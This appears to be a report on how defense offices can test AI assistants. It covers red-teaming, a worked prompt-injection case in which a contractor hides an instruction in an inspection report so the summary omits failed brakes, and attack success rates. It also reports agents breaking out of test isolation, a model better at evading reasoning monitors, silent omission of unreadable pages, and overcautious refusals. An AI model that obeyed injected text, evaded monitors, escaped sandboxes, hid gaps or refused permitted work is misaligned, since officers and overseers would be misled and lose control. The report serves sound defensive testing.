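If page 17 of an inspection report fails to load, the assistant might summarize the other 39 pages without saying so, and the officer would have no reason to suspect a gap. A test with only complete, readable files would never reveal this problem. Testers should damage some files on purpose, by removing an attachment or making a page illegible, and count how often the assistant tells the user that something is missing or unreadable.

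OpenAI reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An office that builds its own agent on GenAI.mil could try similar instructions and rerun the damaged files to see whether they help.

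## Red-teaming the assistant

In red-teaming, testers try to make the assistant misbehave so that its owner learns of a weakness before a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest contractor does. Questions drawn from last month's requests only measure how the assistant performs when nobody is trying to make it fail.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), recommends testing applications built on language models with both benchmarks and red-teaming. In the kit, benchmarks measure an application against known reference points, and red-teaming is used to find blind spots and probe weaknesses that the benchmarks revealed. A benchmark gives a rate, such as 5% of travel questions answered wrong, while a red team mostly produces a list of possible failures. The list helps an office fix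 those failures, but people easily mistake its length for a failure rate.

### Naming the attacker and the harm

Before red-teaming begins, an office should decide who might attack the assistant, what that person can reach and what harm would follow. A red team told only to "break the assistant" will probably return offensive but trivial outputs. The table gives invented entries for the three example uses.

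| | Inspection summary | Travel question | Exercise plan options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A repair contractor whose work failed inspection | A traveler who wants an upgrade | A foreign intelligence service |
| What the attacker can reach | A statement attached to the report | Her own conversation | Road data on a public website |
| Harm | The summary leaves out the failed brakes | She gets a written "yes" to show the finance office | The plan sends trucks over a bridge that cannot carry them |

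The entry for what the attacker can reach limits testers to the access that attacker would have. The contractor can write a statement but cannot edit the assistant's standing instructions. A tester who gets the assistant to omit the failed brakes by editing those instructions has simulated a different attacker, probably an insider with much more access.

A model can cause some harms without an attacker. It might give worse medical advice about one group of patients than another, and a doctor asking in good faith would pass the bad advice on. Red teams often look for faults like this too.

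### Choosing who attacks

Specialists in attacking language models tend to find serious faults quickly because they know the weaknesses of earlier models. But they are scarce, and few would notice if a summary left out a finding that any mechanic would call urgent. A large group of ordinary staff will know the work and ask questions a specialist would not think of, but they vary in skill and many of their attempts repeat each other.

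Automated red-teaming uses one model to write thousands of attacks and another to judge whether they worked. An office can rerun it cheaply after every change. It is weaker at finding new kinds of attack, and its counts of successful attacks include the judging model's mistakes.

A sensible plan for the travel assistant is to have a specialist look for new ways to fool it, then run a thousand automated variations of each to see how often they work. A crowd of testers is worth organizing when recognizing a fault takes professional knowledge, as in medicine. The Federation of American Scientists memo urged the Pentagon to require adversarial testing before deployment, partly to cover uses that its benchmarks miss.

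Whichever method they choose, testers should log every attempt, including failures, and the assistant's configuration at the time. Without the failures, nobody can later work out how often an attack succeeds. If the assistant has tools, someone should also verify that the test environment is cut off from live systems. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as the evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real outside systems during four tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

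### The military medicine pilot

The Pentagon's main public example of crowd red-teaming took place in the fall of 2024. CDAO and Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, tested three popular language models for possible use in summarizing clinical notes and as a medical advice chatbot. CDAO announced the results in January 2025.

More than 200 volunteers took part. According to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), they included clinicians and health care analysts from the agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* said organizers asked participants to imitate real work, such as summarizing a patient's record or seeking clinical advice, and to use fictional cases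 instead of patient data. Reviewers inside and outside the department checked the plan beforehand.

The organizers hid the models' identities, which the spokesperson said was meant to prevent bias. But the department declined to name them afterwards, so a hospital choosing a product today cannot tell whether the pilot tested an earlier version of it.

Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) says participants in the pilot reported more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases." A spokesperson said some involved demographic bias but gave few other details.

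The pilot did well to test two defined uses instead of chat models in general, and to use participants who could recognize a bad clinical answer. CDAO had offered money for findings in an earlier exercise in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. Paying for findings encourages effort, but it may also encourage people to report the same fault in several forms.

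#### What 800 findings can mean

The count does not show how often the models failed, because CDAO did not say how many attempts produced it. If 200 participants held 10 conversations each, 800 findings would mean about two for every five conversations, or one in 25 if they held 100 each. Both rates are plausible, and a hospital might reasonably respond to them quite differently.

Even a rate per attempt would not show how often faults occur in ordinary use, because the participants were looking for them. A busy doctor who wants a summary might trigger a given fault far less often, or more often if real notes are messier than the fictional ones.

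The findings may also overlap. Eight hundred reports could describe 800 faults, or 50 faults each found by 16 people. The total also doesn't show which of the three models was safest. To compare them, the organizers would need a similar number of attempts on each model by people of similar skill, and would have to publish each model's results separately.

A count of faults also doesn't show how many the testers missed. An office can estimate this roughly with two teams that do not share notes. Suppose one team finds 40 distinct faults and the other finds 30, including 20 that the first team also found. The second team has then found half of the first team's faults. If it found about half of all faults, the total is about 60, of which the two teams together have found 50. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy ones.

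CDAO said the exercise would lead to benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and it was writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises. Both would have more lasting value than the count. With a fixed set of cases, for example, a hospital could put the same questions to each new model and calculate a rate. Neither the datasets nor the playbook seems to be public.

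### Rating, fixing and repeating

A long list of findings is hard to act on until someone ranks it. For each finding, raters can record how much harm it could do, how much access an attacker needs, and whether the user would notice. The "worst credible consequence" in the use-case record is a good starting point for rating harm. Two people should rate each finding separately, since a security engineer and a mechanic may disagree about how serious a missing brake test is.

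Testers should also repeat each successful attack. An attack that works 3 times in 50 has an observed success rate of 6%, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Even that wide range is enough to distinguish a rare accident from an attack that works nearly every time.

An office using GenAI.mil cannot retrain Gemini to fix a fault, but it can rewrite its agent's instructions, remove a tool, restrict which documents the agent may read, or stop using the agent for that task. It should also report the fault to the vendor, which may be able to fix it for everyone.

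The red team should then repeat the original attack and try variations that it did not show to whoever made the fix, because a fix that recognizes one exact wording may fail against another. The office should also rerun its ordinary questions. If it stops the contractor's trick by telling the assistant to disregard all instructions in inspection reports, the assistant may also leave out the many legitimate instructions in those reports, such as "replace the brakes before further use."

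### Prompt injection through a supplied document

The contractor in the table would use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a document or web page that the model reads and follows as if the user had given them. The contractor might add a line to the statement telling any AI system to describe the vehicles as fit for service, perhaps where a human reader would not notice it. The officer then uploads the report and asks for a summary, which does not mention the brakes.

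This attack can work because the software gives the model the officer's request and the report as one stretch of text. Vendors train their models to treat the two differently, which helps, but the model has no fully reliable way to tell an instruction from material it should only summarize. The contractor doesn't need a GenAI.mil account because an authorized user uploads the file, so the access controls behind the portal's security authorization don't stop the attack.

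Testers can measure the risk safely by planting a harmless instruction in the kinds of file that staff use. The instruction might ask for a particular word at the end of the summary, so that testers can count how often the word appears. They should then test an instruction that matches the harm they named, since a model may follow a trivial request but not one to hide a safety defect. They should also record whether the assistant warns the user that the file contains something suspicious.

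#### Measured success rates

Published attack success rates vary greatly with the strength of the attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that testers wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time. An organization that tries only well-known attacks may therefore conclude that its assistant is much safer than it is.

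Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) reported a comparison that the security company Gray Swan built and ran. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |

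Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own model did best. The test also used only very strong attacks, so it does not estimate how often an average hostile document would succeed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. But the increase from left to right probably matters more to a defense office than the ranking.

#### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of working each time. A tester who tries it 20 times will most likely see no success and may record the assistant as safe. An attacker who tries it 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200), assuming the tries are independent.

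An attacker might need to write only one document to get 200 tries at the assistant. If 200 staff ask the assistant to summarize the document, each request is a separate try. On a portal with 1.7 million users, a widely shared file could easily reach 200 of them.

If an office wants an attacker with 200 independent tries to have less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the chance of success per try must be below about 0.026%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 11,700 attempts without a single success. Automated testing can run that many attempts for one kind of attack, but no human team could do so for many kinds.

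Real attempts are not fully independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate an attacker's chance of success, as the Gray Swan figures show. At 4.7% per independent attempt, an attacker would succeed within 10 attempts about 38% of the time and within 100 about 99% of the time. The measured rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 33.6% and 63.0%, likely because some targets were much harder than others and further attempts at them added little. The calculation shows how a small success rate can add up over many attempts, but it shouldn't replace a test with repeated attempts.

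#### Filters and limits on tools

If an office puts a filter in front of the model to catch hostile documents, most of the warnings may be false, because nearly all documents are harmless. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless files. Among a million documents, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than one warning in a hundred would be real, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

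Limiting what a successful attack can do is more dependable. If the assistant can only write a summary, the contractor can at worst falsify the summary, and the officer can still check it against the report. If the assistant can also send email, an injected instruction might make it forward the file to someone outside the department. Requiring approval before each message, as with the travel claims, would remove much of that danger.

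### What civilian testers already do

Developers, governments and independent groups now red-team the leading commercial models, often with more skill and better access than a military buyer would have, so a defense office does not have to find every weakness itself.

Developers report some of their own results in system cards. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This matters to a defense buyer who plans to rely on such a monitor. But the developer decides which tests to run and how much to publish.

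Government institutes provide a check from outside the company, as with the US institute's work on injected instructions. Britain's AI Security Institute studies what attackers could do with models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence that these models are capable attackers, but it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT Mil would obey an instruction hidden in an inspection report.

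Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside the companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

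These arrangements give evaluators access that no customer has. An evaluator inside the company might find out whether the developer ignored a warning during training, which a customer cannot learn from the model's answers alone. The arrangements are new, and the companies still control some of what the public sees. A defense department could ask for the unredacted findings as a condition of its contract.

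#### Singapore's starter kit

IMDA's kit is probably the most directly useful civilian guide for an office with its own agent, because it covers whole applications as well as the models inside them. In writing it, IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications, and on comments from more than 60. The kit is voluntary and covers testing before release.

Its procedure has three steps. The developer identifies the relevant risks and sets thresholds, runs the tests, and then decides whether the results meet the thresholds. The kit covers five risks:

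- inaccurate or invented answers;
- bias in decisions;
- undesirable content;
- leaks of sensitive data;
- vulnerability to hostile prompts, including prompt injection.

For each risk, testers first treat the application as a black box and check only its output. If the output is inadequate, they test the parts to find the cause. In the contractor's case, they would first check whether the summary omits the brakes. If it does, they would check whether a filter missed the hidden line or the standing instructions failed to deal with it.

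IMDA does not offer a universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a customer service assistant. It recommends public benchmarks for some risks but none for data leaks, because each application can access different sensitive data.

#### What a buyer can reuse

A buyer can reuse most findings about the model itself. If an institute shows that Gemini follows a type of injected instruction, an office using Gemini should assume the same until its own test shows otherwise. Published collections of attacks are also worth reusing. IMDA lists several, including one from Microsoft that covers instructions hidden in outside material, but cautions that developers may need to adapt them.

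A reassuring result from a commercial product is harder to reuse, because the government version may have different protections. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such a difference between two versions of Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that records a risk score for each request but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A test in which the commercial safeguards stopped an attack would therefore be no evidence that Claude Gov would stop it. Offices should ask Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI how the protections in their government versions differ from those in their commercial ones.

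Everything outside the model needs local testing. A vendor doesn't know which files the travel office has connected, whether any of them lists home addresses, how carefully the clerks read warnings, or which systems an agent could reach on the department's network. An office with only a week for red-teaming should probably spend most of it on these questions and on the documents that outsiders can write to.

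### When a refusal is the failure

A military office needs to rescore some civilian test results before using them. For example, a civilian tester may ask a model how to breach a reinforced door with explosives and count any useful answer as a failure, while a combat engineer preparing a training exercise would count a refusal as a failure.

The choice of criterion can reverse a result. Suppose a civilian test has 200 questions about weapons, and a model refuses 180 of them. The civilian tester counts each refusal as a pass and reports a 90% pass rate. Military reviewers then decide that 150 of the questions are normal for the staff who would use the assistant and that it should refuse only the other 50. If the model refused nine-tenths of each group, it correctly answered 15 of the normal questions and correctly refused 45 of the others, so the same responses now give a pass rate of 30%.

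Civilian testers already accept part of this point. IMDA lists separate benchmarks for content that is harmful or illegal in Western countries, in Singapore and in Southeast Asia, but none for a military setting. It also tells developers to test whether an application has become overcautious.

A defense office can handle the problem by keeping the civilian questions but replacing their labels. Before the test, people who know the work mark each question as one the assistant should answer, should refuse, or should answer only for some users. The engineer's question belongs in the last group, because a supply clerk has no obvious need for the answer. The model cannot verify the engineer's job from the conversation alone, so the office might allow such questions only in an agent it shares with engineers.

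Defense offices still need the assistant to refuse some requests. For example, a sergeant should not be able to get a colleague's medical history by claiming to be a doctor. An assistant that answers every question about explosives may also be easier to manipulate into answering questions about a colleague, so an office that reduces refusals should rerun its red-team attacks afterwards.

Using the wrong version of a product can also cause needless refusals. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and nothing in the record indicated that the CDC was dissatisfied with the outcome.

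### The dispute over usage limits

The CDC's problem came up in court because the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about the larger question of who sets the limits on military use of a model. When they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025, the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and these two kept Claude off the portal.

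Anthropic based its case partly on testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another vendor.

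The department held that it should be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic's hostile conduct in the press meant the department could not trust it to ensure the integrity of its models. Thayer (2026) supported the department on more practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that commanders face operational uncertainty when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

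Testing could help with part of this disagreement. The two sides could in principle agree on a trial and a pass mark for whether Claude is reliable enough for a particular autonomous task. A trial would not settle who should make the decision when the evidence is incomplete, or whether a surveillance program is a good idea even if the software works perfectly.

The limits were also contract terms, not features of the model. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude, and a red team could have probed the model for months without finding them. Likewise, a model can refuse a lawful request even when the contract allows all lawful uses, so offices that use the other vendors' products still have to test for refusals.

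On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a vendor over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also barred defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The company sued in two courts because the Defense Department had relied on two different laws.

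The courts disagreed. On August 27, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that the designation violated one of the two laws, but said the department remains free to choose its AI vendors. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon kept its blacklist in place. Vincent reported on September 11 that the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

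The case under the other law went to a federal appeals court in Washington. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a model can simply decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job and that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority," as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

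Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20, and the dispute appears to have been unresolved at the start of December 2026, with the designation under the second law still in place and Claude still absent from GenAI.mil.

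## Testing staff and assistant together

Staff usually turn a chat assistant's answer into something they sign or send, such as a travel claim, a summary or a plan, so operational testers have to examine how a person does a job with the assistant. The assistant's score when tested alone may be a poor guide to how well the two work together.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference small enough to be chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A hospital that had tested only the model would have expected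 it to help doctors much more than it did.

Newer models and better ways of working have helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its diagnosis before or after making their own. But the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### What a human check is worth

GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check its output, and the service members who spoke to DefenseScoop when the platform launched also thought fact-checking was crucial. Relying on a human to check the output assumes that people notice mistakes often enough, and testers can find out whether they do.

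Suppose 4% of an assistant's drafts contain a serious error. An office whose reviewers catch 70% of these errors sends out 1.2% of drafts with one (0.04 × 0.3), while an office whose reviewers catch 40% sends out 2.4% (0.04 × 0.6). The second office sends out errors twice as often, though both could truthfully record that a person had checked every draft. The first office would also reach 2.4% if it switched to a model that makes serious errors in 8% of drafts.

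Human review can work very well. It cut the share of clinical notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when speech-recognition software had drafted them, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on such tools. That is equivalent to fixing about 88% of the faulty notes. But almost two in three of those notes had errors to find, and the 88% may not hold at a 4% error rate, when reviewers read 24 sound drafts for every faulty one. *For the record* also found that omissions, which matter most in an inspection summary, may be especially hard to catch.

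### Designing a trial

An office needs a trial to find out how many errors its own staff catch. In the inspection example, officers turn 40-page reports into one-page summaries, sometimes with the assistant and sometimes without.

The officers should be picked at random from the list of staff who will do the job, because volunteers tend to like the technology and may be better at using it. They can summarize last month's reports, for which specialists have already listed the findings. Nobody will act on these summaries, so an error cannot leave a truck with bad brakes on the road.

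Officers should work with their usual deadlines and interruptions during the test. Researchers disagree about how time pressure affects people's reliance on automation, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests that the effect may depend on the task. An office should therefore test under its own working conditions instead of relying on results from elsewhere.

Each officer should summarize some reports with the assistant and different ones without it. This removes much of the variation between fast and slow writers. Half of the officers should start with the assistant and half without, because people get better at a task as they repeat it. If everyone worked without the assistant first, improvement from practice would look like an effect of the assistant.

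Staff on GenAI.mil can ignore the assistant, so officers in the trial should be free to ignore it too. Testers should still compare all the work done with the assistant available against all the work done when it was unavailable. If they counted only the officers who chose to use it, the results might reflect differences between those officers and the others rather than the assistant's effect.

Finally, specialists should score the finished summaries without knowing how the officers produced them. Chat models have a recognizable style, so testers should ask the scorers to guess which summaries officers wrote with the assistant. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the scoring was not blind.

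#### Planting errors

If an assistant makes serious errors in 4% of drafts, a short trial will contain too few of these errors to show how well officers catch them. Testers can add known errors to some drafts, for example by deleting a failed brake test result or removing the word "not."

Drafts with planted errors need their own part of the trial, which should only measure how often staff catch the errors. The errors make the assistant look worse than it is, so a comparison of work with and without it should use unaltered drafts.

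*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of error people make when they rely on automation. An error of commission means following bad advice, as when an officer copies a false statement that vehicle 12 passed. An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Testers should plant mistakes that can cause each kind of error, and the officers will probably catch them at different rates.

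Deciding how many errors to plant is harder. If the true catch rate is about 70%, testers need roughly 80 planted errors to estimate it within 10 percentage points. At the natural rate of 4%, that takes 2,000 drafts. Planting an error in every fifth draft takes only 400, but officers may become suspicious after finding a few and then catch more than they would in normal work. A reasonable compromise is to plant errors in a fifth of the drafts for most officers and in far fewer for a smaller group. The smaller group can't provide a precise catch rate, but it could reveal whether the rate is much lower when errors are rarer.

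#### What to measure

The trial should produce at least four measurements, each of which is easy to get wrong.

| Measure | How to record it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time | From opening the report to sending the checked summary | Stopping the clock when the draft appears |
| Final errors | Specialists compare the finished summary with the report | Scoring the assistant's draft |
| Errors caught | Share of planted errors that the officer corrects | Planting only obvious errors |
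| Calibration of trust | Compare the officer's confidence in each summary with its accuracy | Asking only whether she trusts the assistant in general |

Trust is well calibrated when it matches performance. If an officer says she is 90% sure of each of 50 summaries, about 45 should be free of serious errors.

For questions with a right answer, such as travel questions, testers can measure reliance more directly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates from earlier research. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. People who accept everything the AI says score high on the first rate and close to zero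 on the second.

To calculate these rates, testers have to record each person's answer before showing the assistant's. But *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research that found making people decide first also reduces over-reliance, so the measurement itself may make staff look more careful than they are. Testers can check for this by asking only half of the participants for a first answer and comparing the two halves' final errors.

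#### How many documents

Suppose 10% of summaries now go out with a serious error, and the office hopes the assistant will cut this to 5%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall if it is real (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For two separate groups of documents, with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

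The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ at 0.10 and p₂ at 0.05, n is about 430, so the office needs about 860 summaries in all.

The formula assumes that every document is independent, which would take 430 officers in each group writing one summary apiece. Several summaries by one officer are correlated, like rewordings of one test question, so the same correction applies. If each officer writes ten summaries and the correlation between them is 0.1, the office needs 1.9 times as many documents, or about 820 in each group. Writing them would take 82 officers per group, which is far more practical than 430. Having each officer work both with and without the assistant would usually reduce the number of officers needed further.

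Smaller differences require much larger trials. To detect a fall from 2.4% to 1.2%, the gap between the two sets of reviewers above, the office would need about 1,900 independent documents in each group. Few offices could manage this alone, but several that write similar summaries could pool their results.

### How people respond to wrong answers

Much of the best experimental evidence on over-reliance comes from medicine. Like staff officers, doctors are trained professionals who read written material under pressure and receive plausible advice.

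Chanda and colleagues ran the study most relevant to the travel assistant, because their assistant also cited its sources. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the assistant's answers and citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without the assistant, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look at the question.

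The citations had a mixed effect. When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the assistant's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The samples are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. The drop from 92% to 35% is still large enough to worry an office that relies on travelers opening the cited paragraph, because an outdated paragraph that clearly supports the wrong answer might be more persuasive than no citation.

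In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern among 1,372 people solving reasoning puzzles. They secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. Compared with working alone, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. A question like "How sure are you?" is therefore a poor way to detect over-reliance unless testers compare the answers with people's accuracy.

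By these figures, an assistant that is right more than about 38% of the time would improve average accuracy. That threshold is low partly because the puzzles came from a test designed to trip people up, which left much room for improvement. Even a modern assistant may not help a travel clerk who already gets 92% of questions right, since the clerk can gain at most 8 points from a perfect assistant and could lose many more from a flawed one.

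The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. They were also less likely to do so if they had a favorable view of AI, which is another reason not to fill a trial with volunteers.

### Whether training or warnings solve the problem

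An obvious response is to teach staff that the assistant makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, is the most direct evidence on whether such training is enough. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate model output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

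For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3%, while those with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. This gap is an average across all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

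Doctors in the trial were still misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without the assistant, so it can't show whether doctors do worse with a flawed assistant than on their own. The typical GenAI.mil user has probably had much less than 20 hours of training, since staff saw no formal course at the launch.

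Experience seems to protect only partly against wrong suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, a much higher error rate than a useful product would have, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work.

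Other common remedies have also had limited success. Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them how they were doing, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate. Explanations of the AI's reasoning can increase over-reliance, but according to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

This suggests that an office should put more effort into making checks easy than into reminding people to check. The travel assistant could open the regulation at the cited paragraph and show its date. The summary could link every finding to its page, although links won't help an officer find what the summary left out. To catch omissions, she could list the most serious findings herself before seeing the draft, a version of deciding first.

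All of these changes, including GenAI.mil's reminder to double-check, are easy to test. An office could randomly assign half of its staff to a two-hour course, then show the reminder to a random half of the trained staff and a random half of the untrained staff. Everyone would then review drafts with planted errors. Comparing the four groups would show whether either measure raises the share of errors caught, and whether it still does three months later.

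### Comparison with present practice

Studies with planted errors can make an assistant look worse than it is because they focus on the cases where it fails. An office therefore also has to compare assisted work with what its staff produce now, just as it would compare the travel assistant's error rate with that of its clerks.

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, made this comparison using the records of 107 real patients. For each patient, one general cardiologist wrote an assessment with a language model's help and another wrote one without it. Specialists judged the assessments without knowing which were assisted. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

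Cardiologists using the assistant in this trial reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. Yet the assisted work contained about half as many errors overall, which a test that counted only those hallucinations would not have shown. Many of the researchers worked for Google, which built the system, and only nine cardiologists took part, so other hospitals should repeat the trial before relying on the exact figures. Still, the result is good evidence that an assistant that makes serious mistakes can improve the finished work.

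An office needs both kinds of test. The comparison with unaltered drafts shows whether staff do better overall with the assistant. The planted errors show how well staff catch the assistant's errors, which becomes important if a new version makes more errors or different ones.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has run some of the main public US trials of AI for military planning. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software companies spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The tools are specialized, so we can learn little from the results about general chat assistants such as Gemini or ChatGPT, but they do show what a defense trial can measure.

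In DASH 2, held in July 2025, crews chose weapons for targets. AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with similar accuracy, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour.

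That is about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them. The tools did rank their suggestions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), so crews might need to read only the first few. The published accounts don't include two figures that would be more useful, how often the top suggestion was sound and how often crews accepted a bad one.

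Officials also gave different figures for the speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said the machines were sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software took about 8 seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make it 120 times faster (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The two officers may have been timing different steps.

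The general added that some of the machine's options would not have worked. He gave the example of pairing a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. This would be a good error to plant in a test, because the option looks reasonable until someone checks the weather.

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the tools wrote whole courses of action. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for human planners, who took about 19 minutes. Organizers observed no hallucinations.

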